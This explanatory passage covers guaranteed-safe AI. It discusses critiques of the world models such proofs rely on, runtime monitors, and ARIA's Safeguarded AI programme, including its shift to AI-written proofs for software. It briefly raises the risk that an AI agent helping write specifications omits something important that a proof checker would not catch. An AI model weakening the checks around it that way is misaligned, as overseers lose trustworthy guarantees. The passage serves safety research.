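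Critics object mainly to the world model. Engineers have good equations for a water tank or a power grid, but not for how readers will respond to an email or how a society will respond to a new technology. A proof based on a wrong model may be worse than none if people trust it. Supporters can answer that a model can deliberately allow for more than will really happen, and that a monitor can hand control to a simple backup when observations stop fitting the model. Such a monitor would help with the water tank, whose shield stops protecting it once the inflow exceeds the model's limit. It helps less when the first sign that the model is wrong is the harm itself, or when there is no safe backup.

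Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most prominent attempt to put such ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme. It started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

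In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership said general models would probably soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work to tools for writing and checking proofs.

The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, set out a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI agents would write software along with proofs that it is correct. Until now, people have had to write such proofs slowly by hand. There is good precedent in an earlier American programme, where hand-verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel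 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter.

Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to examine them. She lists as an open question how much the approach depends on the AI agents being reliable and aligned. An agent that helps write the specification can leave out something important, and a checker that only rejects invalid proofs would not catch the omission.

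ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight new projects on proofs for software and hardware in use. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems that contain AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Most of this work concerns ordinary code, including the barriers around an agent, and would not make a large language model inside those barriers any easier to verify.
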